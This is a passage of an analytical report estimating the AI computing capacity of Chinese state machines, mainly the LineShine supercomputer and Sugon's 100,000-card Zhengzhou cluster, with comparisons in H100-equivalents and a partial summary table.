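LineShine ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2026 with 2.198 EFLOPS in FP64. It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Like the Sunway computers, it has no separate accelerators, but its memory is much faster than theirs and its processors use standard Arm instructions. Its 16-bit peak is about 10,900 PFLOPS, slightly more than the stated speed of the part of Cloud Brain III now in trial operation. So far scientists have used it mostly for simulations, and no developer has announced a large language model trained on it.

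Lu Yutong, who directs the national centers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, led LineShine's design team, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). Dongarra dates the start of hardware development to 2023. The center unveiled the machine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026).

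It is less clear who made the processor, the LX2. Dongarra notes that neither the manufacturer nor the production process is public. Morgan writes that the center designed it with Huawei (*A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, 2026). This is plausible, since Zhou, Wang and colleagues used Huawei's math library to train a model on LineShine (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026). The center has been on the US Entity List since 2021, so its suppliers have a reason not to disclose their involvement.

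### The LX2 processor

LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. An LX2 has 304 cores in eight clusters of 38. Cozma (2026) reports in *TOP500 at ISC’26* that each cluster physically contains 40 cores, two of them switched off. Spare cores let a manufacturer use chips with small defects.

Every core can use a matrix unit, which takes the place of a separate accelerator. The unit follows Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension, or SME, which Apple's M4 and several recent phone chips also support, according to *SMEPilot* (2026). Its main instruction calculates an "outer product". In FP64 the unit takes a column of eight numbers and a row of eight, multiplies every possible pair, and adds the 64 products to a running table. That makes 128 operations per clock cycle, so the peak of one processor is

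304 cores × 1.55 billion cycles per second × 128 operations ≈ 60.3 trillion operations per second,

which matches the published figure. A matrix multiplication is a long series of outer products, so the design suits neural networks well. Programs that don't fit this pattern have to use the ordinary vector units. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a study on a pilot system with LX2s, puts the matrix instruction at about four times the FP64 speed of the vector one, so those programs can reach only about a quarter of the peak.

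Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory inside the chip package, which supplies about 4 trillion bytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of slower DDR5, the type of memory found in ordinary servers. Cozma calls 32 gigabytes relatively small for a processor of this scale and suspects that the fast memory is a Chinese development rather than conventional high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 广东省高性能计算学会's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026), based on the center's own release, calls it the first Chinese-made HBM.

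The LX2's fast memory has very high bandwidth relative to the chip's computing speed. The chip needs only about 60 operations per byte to keep its 16-bit units busy, a fifth as many as an H100 and a third as many as OceanLight's chip. This should help with the parts of a neural network that do little work on each piece of data, as long as the data is already in the 32 gigabytes of fast memory.

### Speed by number format

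LineShine's AI capacity depends heavily on the number format, as the peak speeds show.

| Format | One LX2 | Whole machine | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 TFLOPS | 2.74 EFLOPS | about 41,000 |
| FP16 | 241.2 TFLOPS | 10.9 EFLOPS | about 11,000 |
| INT8 | 960 trillion operations per second | 40.2 or 43.5 billion billion operations per second | about 20,000 or 22,000 |

(A TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second.) The sums for the two AI formats are

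10,940 PFLOPS at FP16 ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 11,060,

40,200 POPS at INT8 ÷ 1.979 POPS per H100 ≈ 20,300.

The LX2 is four times as fast in INT8 as in FP16, while the H100 is only twice as fast. Epoch AI's 8-bit method would therefore rate LineShine almost twice as highly as a 16-bit comparison would. The lower, 16-bit figure is a better measure for training, because developers who train at 8 bits mostly use FP8, which is not among the LX2's published formats.

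The uncertainty in the INT8 total comes from Dongarra's report. It lists 1,920 trillion operations per second for each node, which makes 43.5 billion billion for 22,680 nodes, but it gives the total as 40.2 billion billion. Several other figures in the report also disagree. In one place it gives each processor 64 gigabytes of fast memory, which is the amount per node, and it describes the LX2 as having two compute dies, then one further down the same page. Its comparison table lists 13,698,720 cores, while the TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440. The lower number matches 604 cores per node instead of 608, so it looks like a multiplication error. Only the INT8 discrepancy, about 8 percent, affects a comparison with AI clusters.

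TechRadar mistakenly gives LineShine a total of 2.45 million cores. Its own figures of 40,960 processors with 304 cores each multiply to 12.45 million.

LineShine also has a measured result for low-precision arithmetic, which Cloud Brain III still lacks. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of equations as the TOP500 test, but does most of the arithmetic in shorter formats and then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 EFLOPS, well behind the 16.7 EFLOPS of El Capitan, the American machine it had displaced at the top of the main list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) notes that LineShine's result is only 3.6 times its FP64 score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan, and attributes the modest gain to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The chip's design limits the gain to about four times, so LineShine came close to its maximum.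 It also reached about 72 percent of its FP16 peak, good evidence that the matrix units work at full scale on large, regular calculations.

### Power

LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during the TOP500 test. At 690 watts each, the processors account for about 31 megawatts of that, and memory, network and other parts make up the rest.

Matching LineShine's FP16 speed would take 11,060 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts, a third of LineShine's total. This assumes that each H100 uses up to 700 watts itself, or about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. Over a month of training, LineShine would use roughly 20 gigawatt-hours more electricity than the H100s. The gap is smaller at INT8, where matching LineShine would take 22,000 H100s drawing about 29 megawatts.

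The comparison is reversed for simulation, where matching LineShine's FP64 peak would take about 41,000 H100s drawing about 53 megawatts. LineShine's energy efficiency is respectable but not outstanding among scientific machines. It performs 52 billion FP64 operations per second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan and 73 billion for the most efficient computer on the June list.

These comparisons use peak speed, and the 42.2-megawatt figure comes from the least strict of the three measurement levels the TOP500 accepts. Power use during AI training could differ. But these details could not account for a threefold gap, and a buyer who wanted only AI training would have little reason to choose this design if GPUs were available. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* attributes China's recent CPU-only machines largely to American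 limits on GPU exports. That may be part of the explanation, although a center that mainly serves simulation has other reasons to want FP64.

### What scientists have run on it

Research teams used LineShine for 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, the main annual award for scientific work on supercomputers. Dongarra counts three finalists for the prize and three for its climate version. He describes nine applications in some detail, and AI training is the main task in two of them.

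| Application | Reported result | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global climate at 1-kilometer resolution | About one simulated year per day with atmosphere and ocean together | Neural networks replace some physics calculations and cut the computing cost by 62 percent |
| Drug screening | 10 trillion candidate compounds in 22.6 hours | A model searches for promising compounds, and simulations periodically correct it |
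| Brain simulation | 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses | No training of a model on data |
| Learned atomic models | Up to 11.5 billion parameters | Training is the main task |
| Compression of satellite images | Reconstruction from very small files | Training is the main task |

The climate project also includes a weather model that uses AI throughout. In two hours on 20,000 nodes, it ran 10,240 slightly different versions of a forecast together, combined them with observations and predicted the weather 30 days ahead. Once trained, such a model needs far less computing per forecast than a physical simulation, so a center can run thousands of versions and measure how much they differ.

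In the drug project, the AI part is fast and the physical simulations are slow. Running them in step would leave most of the machine idle, so the team scheduled them separately. The model learns by trial and error which parts of the chemical space are worth exploring, and proposes only compounds that chemists could make with known reactions. The project involves some training, but Dongarra does not say how much.

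*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation of how neurons send pulses to one another, so its synapse count is not a count of model parameters like BaGuaLu's 174 trillion. The simulation ran at 24.4 PFLOPS, about 1 percent of the FP64 peak of the nodes it used, because tracking pulses mostly involves moving small pieces of data.

Most of the other projects are simulations of turbulence, earthquakes, aircraft and materials. The quantum-mechanics program XLSDFT is a Gordon Bell finalist, according to 张 (2026) in *WEC2026世界算力博览会盛启，共绘算力产业新图景*. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) describes a quantum-mechanical calculation on LineShine.

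### The best-documented training run

Zhou and colleagues trained interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists can calculate these with quantum mechanics, but a trained model is about a hundred times faster. The training data contained 473 million arrangements of atoms, from single molecules to crystals.

The largest version had 11.5 billion parameters, of which it used 2.89 billion at a time. On 20,480 nodes, training reached 1.2 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), or 24 percent of the peak for that format. Including startup time, it averaged 1.03 EFLOPS, or 21 percent. This is about the speed BaGuaLu reached on OceanLight, but in a higher-precision number format.

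The run was short. The team measured 1,000 training steps, and the published speeds and start-up times imply that these took about two and a half hours. At 1.2 EFLOPS that comes to

1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second × 9,000 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations,

or 0.6 percent of the computation behind Peng Cheng Laboratory's PengCheng Mind. The TOP500 test itself was a bigger calculation. With 37.6 million equations, it took about 3.6 × 10²² operations and four and a half hours.

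Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest version, with 1.09 billion parameters, citing limited time and computing power. It performed at or near the level of the best existing models on many chemistry and materials science tests, so the method produces a useful model. But the team had also been using a second supercomputer, CNIS, and doesn't specify which one trained the finished model.

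CNIS, which has 45,056 GPU-type accelerators, ran the same model at 1.05 EFLOPS, or 36 percent of its FP32 peak. LineShine was slightly faster in total but used its hardware less efficiently.

LineShine also needed more work than CNIS. On an eighth of each machine, the team's optimizations made the largest model 2.9 times as fast on CNIS and 5 times as fast on LineShine, where a step had originally taken 40.7 seconds. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, runs on LineShine, but its version for ordinary processors can't overlap calculation with communication the way its GPU version does. The team built a substitute that assigned 32 cores in every cluster of 38 to calculation, five to communication and one to the operating system. They also found that PyTorch's standard operations made limited use of the fast memory, so they wrote code to copy each layer's data into it while the processor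 was still working on the previous layer.

Training a language model would be easier in some respects than training an interatomic potential, which calculates forces as the rate at which energy changes when an atom moves. To train the potential on forces, the software must calculate how that rate changes with each parameter, which doubles the computation and memory needed. The team also had to use FP32 to keep the predictions accurate. A language model doesn't need this extra calculation and can be trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which would double the peak speed.

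TechRadar and Tom's Hardware both reported 1.54 EFLOPS "of AI training performance" for LineShine, a figure that probably comes from the satellite compression model. It is about 16 percent of the peak performance of 20,480 nodes if the team used FP16, or about 31 percent if it used FP32. The figure measures speed, so it isn't evidence of a long training run.

### Language models on LineShine

Official descriptions of LineShine mention large models but mostly refer to running them. In Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), Lei Kai, deputy director of the Shenzhen Computer Federation, lists "scientific AI and large-model inference" among the machine's uses. 张 reports that the exhibits at an October 2026 trade fair in Shenzhen covered "large-model deployment". Before the launch, Mujtaba wrote in *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops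 With 47,000 CPUs* that the machine would support models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests running models that others have trained.

The Guangdong High Performance Computing Society (广东省高性能计算学会) lists training large scientific models among the uses the center has already tested. The atomic models fit that description. Neither the society nor the center names a general-purpose language model.

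At the October fair, the cloud company 并行科技 (Paratera) and the center launched a platform that offers LineShine to manufacturers. Paratera also sells access to Z.ai's GLM language models through its own service, but 张 doesn't connect that service to LineShine.

Little public data exists on how well LineShine runs transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. Dongarra reports that new software for attention, the step in which a transformer computes how the words in a text relate to one another, ran on average 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier version. An improvement that large mainly reflects how slow the earlier software was. He also reports a utilization of over 40 percent for the matrix units, but this is a general result for the new methods, not a measurement of a complete transformer. Nobody has published how many tokens per second LineShine processes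 when training a language model, a figure the group at Beihang University provided for the Tianhe chips.

### One machine for simulation and AI

Lu Yutong calls LineShine "a truly viable solution" for combining supercomputing and AI. According to Xinhua, the argument is that computers with separate GPUs lose time copying data between the main processor and the accelerator, are hard to program and leave hardware idle. An LX2 does the work of both the main processor and the accelerator, so it avoids this copying.

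This helps programs that switch constantly between simulation and AI, as the climate and drug projects do. It matters much less for pure AI training, because GPU software keeps the model and most of the intermediate results in the GPU's own memory. LineShine also requires some copying, since Zhou and colleagues had to move data by hand between the slow memory and the fast 32 gigabytes. Their solution raised memory bandwidth by up to 1.4 times.

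The difficulty is that LineShine's fast memory is split into very small pieces, not that the total is too small. All the LX2s together have about 1.45 million gigabytes, while 11,060 H100s with 80 gigabytes each have about 885,000. But each cluster of 38 cores has only four gigabytes of its own, and the machine has over 360,000 such clusters. A trillion-parameter model, at 14 bytes per parameter, would fill the fast memory of at least 438 LX2s, compared with 175 H100s. The engineers could keep part of the model in the slow memory, but would then again depend on copying.

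Splitting work across more nodes requires more communication between them. Each LineShine node can send 1.6 trillion bits per second, which is a lot for a node with about half the 16-bit speed of one H100. The network cards sit inside the processor package and can read both kinds of memory directly. Capacity between the two halves of the machine is more limited. Dongarra gives a figure of at least 3,500 trillion bits per second, around a fifth of the roughly 18,000 trillion that the nodes in one half could send together.

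As on OceanLight, this would be worst for sparse language models. Zhou and colleagues' model was also sparse, but small enough that they could split each copy over a small group of processes and use the rest of the machine for more copies. Efficiency stayed at 90 percent with eight times as many nodes and eight times as much data per step. When they kept the data per step fixed, eight times as many nodes made training only about four times as fast. Language model developers face a similar limit because, beyond some point, more data per step no longer helps the model learn faster.

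Starting a job on the full machine took 24 minutes. That is short compared with a run of several weeks, but every failure that forced a restart would add another 24 minutes, and a machine with 45,360 processors will have many such failures.

LineShine could still be used to train language models. If it sustained 20 percent of its FP16 peak, it could repeat PengCheng Mind's training in about ten days, or in about 20 days at the 1.03 EFLOPS that Zhou and colleagues averaged. At 20 percent of peak, the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 Turbo would take nearly four months. Training would occupy the whole machine, making it unavailable to the universities, manufacturers and drug companies the center is supposed to serve, and the developer would first have to write much of the software. Shenzhen also has a separate 14,000P cluster for AI, which would be easier for a local developer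 to use.

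## The accelerator cluster at the Zhengzhou node of the National Supercomputing Internet

The cluster in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, probably has about eight times as many accelerators as the running part of Cloud Brain III. The server maker Sugon announced in July 2026 that the cluster, which has 100,000 Chinese-made cards, was complete. Called Sugon 8000, or Dengfeng, it is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, the ministry-backed platform that gives users access to computers at many Chinese centers. The cluster's peak speed equals that of roughly 17,000 to 49,000 H100s, and even the low estimate exceeds LineShine's 16-bit speed. The cluster's owner is unclear, so it is hard to count as a state holding.

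### From 30,000 cards to 100,000

Sugon builds the cluster from a standard unit called scaleX, which it first showed publicly in December 2025. Each unit has 16 cabinets of 640 accelerators, or 10,240 in total, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025). Three units began trial operation in Zhengzhou in February 2026, as Sugon's auditor told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in a filing about a planned bond (大信会计师事务所, *审核问询函之回复报告*, 2026). Together they have 30,720 accelerators, which explains the "30,000" in news reports.

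The cluster reached 60,000 cards in April, according to Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*. The node formally opened on July 9, and Sugon declared the 100,000-card cluster complete the next day. Ten units would have 102,400 cards, which is consistent with the figure of "more than 100,000" in 赵's *国家超算互联网核心节点，央视《超级工程》开播* (2026), a report on a television documentary about the machine.

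China's national planning commission was more cautious: its spokesperson told a press conference on July 31 that "tens of thousands" (数万张) of domestic AI chips were running stably in Zhengzhou, according to 赵's *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (2026). That phrase normally means fewer than 100,000. The spokesperson may have been speaking loosely or using an older figure, or some of the newest cards may not yet have been in regular service. Journalists have visited the machine room, so the cluster certainly exists, but the exact number of cards still comes from Sugon and the node's staff.

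*算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (师 and 郭, 2026), a provincial newspaper report from one of those visits, wrongly calls Dengfeng the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards. xAI's Memphis cluster had already reached that size by late 2024, with much faster chips.

### Chips, cabinets and network

The launch announcement names only one chip supplier, crediting "Hygon and other domestic chips", according to 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026). Hygon is a Chinese chip designer with close ties to Sugon, and both have been under US Entity List restrictions since 2019. Hygon calls its accelerator the DCU, which its *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its annual report, describes as a general-purpose GPU that supports every level of precision.

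China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) mentions six types of domestic chip. These probably include ordinary processors and chips for the network and storage, since a cluster needs those as well as accelerators. The accelerators could come from more than one company. 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) reports that the design allows several brands of card in one system and works with CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's GPUs. The cluster's speed is uncertain mainly because the announcements don't name a card model.

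The system handles number formats from FP64 to INT8. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told a reporter that it does so without separate sections for simulation and AI (杨, *探访国家超算互联网核心节点*, 2026). A chemist can therefore simulate molecules in FP64 and train a model on the results without moving the data to another cluster. However, FP64 circuits take up chip space that a designer could otherwise use for 16-bit arithmetic.

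Packing 640 cards into one cabinet is unusual. Tao (2026) notes in *China's AI compute* that Huawei's Atlas 950 has 64 per cabinet. Tao also warns against ranking systems by such figures, because some vendors report cards per cabinet, others cards per cluster and others chips delivered. A dense cabinet shortens the cables between cards, but it isn't necessarily faster than several cabinets of better chips.

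Sugon's cooling design for the cluster allows for about a megawatt of heat per cabinet. The servers sit in a fluorinated liquid that boils at 50 degrees Celsius, and the vapor carries the heat away. Water from a nearby lake absorbs the heat through an exchanger and flows back. Sugon puts the cluster's power usage effectiveness at 1.04, meaning that cooling and other overheads add 4 percent to the electricity the computers use.

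Sugon spent three years developing the network, scaleFabric. It carries 400 gigabits per second and uses remote direct memory access, a technique that a few foreign suppliers had dominated. 杨 reports an end-to-end delay of 0.9 microseconds and says a single network section can hold more than 110,000 cards. In principle, one job could therefore use the whole cluster without crossing between separate networks.

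The cluster is hard to use efficiently because, when 100,000 cards work on one job, a single slow or broken card makes all the others wait. 师 and 郭 compare this to conducting a choir of 100,000 people in which the back rows can't see the conductor and hear everything late. Sugon advertises a 55 percent improvement in accelerator utilization for scaleX but doesn't state the baseline, so the figure could mean a rise from 20 to 31 percent or from 40 to 62 percent.

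### How fast it is

Sugon rates a 10,240-card unit at more than 5 EFLOPS, or about 0.488 PFLOPS per card. It doesn't give the number format. If the rating is FP16, the whole cluster comes to

100,000 × 0.488 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 49,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese users, implies a much lower figure. It estimates that Hygon has sold 160,000 accelerators with the combined 8-bit speed of 26,560 H100s. At that average of 0.166 H100s per card, 100,000 Hygon cards would equal about 17,000 H100s.

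Two other assumptions give intermediate estimates. evokernel-specs' *海光 DCU K100*, an unofficial specification list, puts the Hygon K100 card at 192 trillion operations per second in FP16 and twice that in INT8. Sugon's 5 EFLOPS could also be an 8-bit figure, which would halve the highest estimate.

| Assumption about the cards | Speed per card (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents for 100,000 cards |
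|---|---|---|
| Sugon's rating is FP16 | 488 in FP16 | about 49,000 |
| Sugon's rating is 8-bit | 488 at 8 bits | about 25,000 |
| All cards are K100s | 192 in FP16, 384 in INT8 | about 19,000 |
| All cards match ChinaTalk's Hygon average | about 330 at 8 bits | about 17,000 |

The lowest estimate is probably somewhat too low. ChinaTalk's average includes older chips, while Sugon built this cluster in 2026 and presumably used recent ones. The Zhengzhou cluster alone would also account for almost two-thirds of the 160,000 cards that ChinaTalk attributes to Hygon, so either Hygon has sold more than that or the cluster contains other brands.

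The highest estimate requires a card about 2.5 times as fast as the K100 in FP16. A new generation of chips can deliver a gain that large, but the 8-bit reading requires only a 27 percent improvement. Sugon's rating is less informative than Huawei's because it doesn't specify the number format. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Huawei rated its 1,024-card system at 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in a 4-bit format, as 杨 reported.

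Three other published figures offer rough checks. The first comes from 大象新闻's *依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (2026), a Henan television report that compares the cluster's peak to all of humanity calculating for 200 years. Eight billion people doing one sum per second for that long would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ sums. If the cluster does the same in one second, its speed is 50 EFLOPS. This matches ten scaleX units at Sugon's rating, but the comparison is probably based on that rating, so it isn't independent evidence. The report also doesn't give a number format.

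Sugon's May 2026 bond filing suggests a lower figure for the cluster. It gives "over 10 EFLOPS" as the total AI computing power that the company had built and operated, across more than 30 cities. The 60,000 cards then in Zhengzhou would have provided more than 29 EFLOPS by Sugon's own rating, but only 11.5 EFLOPS at the K100's FP16 speed. The filing may repeat an old number or leave out machines that Sugon built for others to operate.

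The provincial total also fits a lower speed better. Henan reported 60 EFLOPS of computing power in July and again in September. According to the television report, one China Unicom site has more than 20 EFLOPS, so adding a 49-EFLOPS cluster would bring the two sites alone to more than 69 EFLOPS. But officials may have compiled the provincial total before the last 40,000 cards arrived, and it may use a different format.

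None of these checks narrows the range much. The card's model number and the number format used for the 5-EFLOPS rating would settle the peak speed. A result from HPL-MxP, the low-precision benchmark on which LineShine reached 7.92 EFLOPS, would be better still because it would show that the cards can work together at scale.

### Who owns it

The Ministry of Science and Technology guided the construction of the National Supercomputing Internet, according to China Daily. In its 2024 white paper, the network's consortium also credits the industry ministry with guidance. These statements concern the network as a whole, so they don't show that either ministry paid for or owns the cards in Zhengzhou.

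Henan's governor, Wang Kai, and Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, announced the opening together (赵, *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*, 2026). In 2024 the province planned to reach 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, and a 100,000-card cluster helps meet that target. The province also gives small companies vouchers for computing power, worth up to 50 million yuan a year in total. These facts show political support and some subsidy for users, but they don't show that the province owns the cluster.

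The bond filing is the best document on Sugon's role. It describes the first three Zhengzhou clusters with the word *chengjian* (承建), meaning Sugon took on the job of building them, and cites them as evidence that Sugon's product has a market. That wording suggests Sugon built them for a customer, but the filing doesn't name one.

In the same filing, Sugon says it plans to raise up to 8 billion yuan, including 3.5 billion for a project on advanced AI clusters. Of that 3.5 billion, about 2.6 billion is for engineers' pay, materials and other development costs, and only 405 million is for equipment, mainly for development and testing. The project will produce the next generation of scaleX, so its budget doesn't show what the Zhengzhou cluster cost or who paid for it.

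Sugon also appears to run the service. He Mujun, president of its computing services unit 曙光智算, presented the platform's user figures in July and discussed its plans in November, when the node gained a connection to a quantum computer (河南日报, *河南省首个“量超智融合计算系统”上线国家超算互联网*, 2026). Companies in this business often run machines for others, so this doesn't settle who owns the cluster either.

Zhengzhou's older supercomputing center, whose computer is called Songshan, is a separate institution. Zhengzhou University, the center's main builder, was still buying services for it in December 2021, when it signed a 1.465 million yuan contract for network security (郑州大学, 2021). 师 and 郭 interview the center's director about Songshan and the node's staff about Dengfeng, and treat the two as different projects.

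The node is easy to confuse with the older center because their names are similar and both have a role in AI. In 2023 the science ministry gave the older center permission to prepare a public AI computing platform, also called Songshan, according to 高新时报 (2023). There is no sign that the center owns the 100,000 cards, so it would be a mistake to count them as its property.

The cluster could belong to a public company set up by the province, to Sugon, or to a joint venture. If the provincial company owns it, it would be a state holding, but not one that belongs to a laboratory or a national supercomputing center. Sugon is listed on the Shanghai exchange, though it has its own links to the state through its affiliation with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The cluster is therefore state-backed, but it has not been shown to be state-owned.

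Counting the Zhengzhou cluster as a state holding would greatly increase the total. The running part of Cloud Brain III and LineShine together equal about 21,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Adding Zhengzhou would raise that to between 38,000 and 70,000. Any total for state holdings should list the cluster on a separate line so that readers can see how much including it changes the result.

### The National Supercomputing Internet

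The network works more like an online marketplace than a single computer. The consortium's white paper describes a business model in which computer owners, the companies that run applications and the developers who write them cooperate and bring in money to sustain the service. A user submits a job through a website, and the system finds a suitable machine to run it.

In April 2026 the network provided access to more than 200,000 GPUs. By July it provided access to 250,000 GPUs and 3.5 million processor cores at more than 30 centers, according to 赵's *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* (2026). These GPUs are "reachable", meaning that the network does not own them but can send work to them when their owners make them available. The total does not show how many are free at a given moment, how fast they are, or whether a program written for one brand will run on another.

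Zhengzhou's 100,000 cards make up 40 percent of the network's 250,000, assuming the network's total includes all of them. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some cards twice. Between April and July, the network's total rose by about 50,000 and Zhengzhou's by 40,000, so most of the growth may have come from Zhengzhou.

The phrase "core node" is also confusing because it refers to both the cluster and a control center for the whole network. The control center manages operations, schedules computing resources and matches supply with demand, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026). Staff in Zhengzhou can therefore send jobs to machines in other cities, but those machines aren't part of Dengfeng. China Computing Net, the Peng Cheng Laboratory project, is a separate network.

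The provincial newspaper's case for the site's location confuses network delay between cities with delay inside the cluster. Sun Wei, an expert at the node's engineering center, told the paper that Zhengzhou's position on China's internet backbone is an advantage for scheduling computing power, and a researcher at the provincial academy of social sciences added that data can reach most major cities within 5 milliseconds. Both points matter to people sending jobs to Zhengzhou from elsewhere. But the article (师 and 郭) also gives the sensitivity of large-model training to network delay as a reason for the choice. The cluster's cards exchange data inside one facility, where the delay is about 5,000 times shorter and doesn't depend on where the facility is.

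### What people run on it

The cluster was full within its first week. 赵 reports an average of more than 150,000 jobs a day and a peak of more than 500,000. If all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, they would provide 2.4 million card-hours a day, so the average job would use

2,400,000 card-hours ÷ 150,000 jobs = 16 card-hours.

The average job uses 16 card-hours, which is one card for 16 hours or 16 cards for one hour. Training PengCheng Mind, Peng Cheng Laboratory's 2023 language model, took more than six million card-hours at 30 percent utilization, about 400,000 times as much. The Zhengzhou cluster has certainly run some large jobs, which don't show up in an average dominated by many tiny ones. But it handles 150,000 jobs a day, so it isn't spending all its time on a single model.

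"Full" normally means that the scheduler has assigned every card to a job, even if the job uses only a small part of the card's speed. Some of the early demand came from free offers. New users receive 200 card-hours, enough to run one card for about eight days, plus 10 million language model tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage. They can earn up to 1,000 more card-hours by inviting friends.

Demand from researchers seems real. One AI institute in Zhengzhou told the provincial newspaper that a single training run took about 500 GPUs and 400,000 card-hours, or roughly 33 days. The institute had been renting cards from commercial suppliers, who sometimes took them back mid-run, and it couldn't work on several projects at once. With cards of similar speed, Dengfeng could host 200 such runs simultaneously.

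The node's promoters most often mention scientific simulations when describing its large jobs. The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used 45,000 cards for an atom-level simulation, the largest single job with a published card count. Other teams simulated 3.16 trillion atoms, a turbulent flow divided into 328 trillion cells, and a brain with 86 billion neurons. By the launch, Sugon had optimized more than 300 applications for the cluster, and more than 70 of them could run on 10,000 cards, about one scaleX unit or a tenth of the machine.

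These results show that the hardware can support large jobs, but not that it can sustain one for months, since a program can show good scaling in an hour.

Language model training on the cluster has so far been smaller in scale than the largest simulations. Li told Yang that leading Chinese AI companies had completed full pretraining runs at the 10,000-card level for their latest language models and for world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. He did not name the companies or give the models' sizes. Such runs could still be substantial, because one 10,240-card unit at 30 percent utilization could repeat PengCheng Mind's training in about two to six weeks, depending on card speed.

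Li said that, "regrettably," no large model could yet run on the full cluster of 100,000 cards. Engineering problems remained, and a developer given all the cards would still find it hard to improve its model's performance. Sugon needs to work with model developers on the training algorithms. Li's account is better evidence than the promotional statements about trillion-parameter models, because an executive with a product to sell has little reason to invent this limitation.

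Running a shared service also makes long training runs harder to accommodate. A job on 10,000 cards cannot start until all of them are free at once. Either the scheduler holds each card idle as its previous job ends until it has enough, or the operator reserves a block in advance and turns other users away. The job then occupies those cards for weeks. The 10,000-card pretraining runs suggest that Sugon sometimes commits cards in this way, but reserving all ten units for one developer would mean suspending a service that its backers present as computing power for everyone, from universities to small companies.

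Running trained models fits the service better, because users' requests are small and independent. The node already offers more than 400 models this way. Li estimated that the whole cluster could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's current demand for tokens. According to the Henan television report, China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so the cluster's share would be about 7 to 14 trillion a day, or roughly 800 to 1,600 tokens per second from each card.

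The node's latest addition, a superconducting quantum computer, joined on November 28, 2026. The round-trip delay between it and the supercomputing cluster is 2.13 microseconds. Researchers hope to use the two together for research on new materials and drugs. The quantum computer does not increase the node's capacity for training language models.

### A second system with a Beijing institute

When Sugon declared Dengfeng complete, it also announced a partnership with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing (北京科学智能研究院) to develop and build a second all-Chinese system with 100,000 cards. Like the first, it is to combine supercomputing and AI. The launch announcement doesn't specify the location, completion date, chip model or budget, or whether the institute would own the machine or only help design and use it.

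For now, the second system adds nothing to any total of working computers. Sugon expanded from 30,000 cards to 100,000 in Zhengzhou in about five months, which suggests it could build another cluster fairly quickly if it can get the chips. But 100,000 more cards would be a large order for Hygon, equal to almost two-thirds of all the accelerators ChinaTalk estimates it has sold.

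## How large the state holdings are next to private fleets

In late 2026, the state laboratories and national supercomputing centers were running computers equal to roughly 29,000 to 44,000 H100s, or between 1 and 2 percent of China's AI computing power. The Zhengzhou cluster would add 17,000 to 49,000 if it were counted as theirs. At a single site in Inner Mongolia, Huawei has more computing power than all the laboratories and centers combined. The state's share rises to around a tenth if the telecom operators are included.

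### Adding up the machines

The table gives each machine's size at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, because foreign estimates of China's total use 8-bit speeds and the official Chinese total uses 16-bit speeds (FP16). The choice of precision matters most for LineShine. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 may be no faster at 8 bits than at 16, in which case their 8-bit figures should be half of those shown.

| Machine | Owner | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
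|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Peng Cheng Laboratory | running | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Cloud Brain III, first 10,000 PFLOPS | Peng Cheng Laboratory | trial operation | 5,050 to 10,100 | 5,050 to 10,100 |
| Cloud Brain III, other 6,000 PFLOPS | Peng Cheng Laboratory | planned | 3,000 to 6,100 | 3,000 to 6,100 |
| "Ten-thousand-card" cluster | Zhejiang Lab | built, chip unknown | 2,600 to 8,100 | 2,600 to 8,100 |
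| LineShine | Shenzhen center | running | 11,100 | 20,300 to 22,000 |
| OceanLight | probably the Wuxi center | running | 6,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
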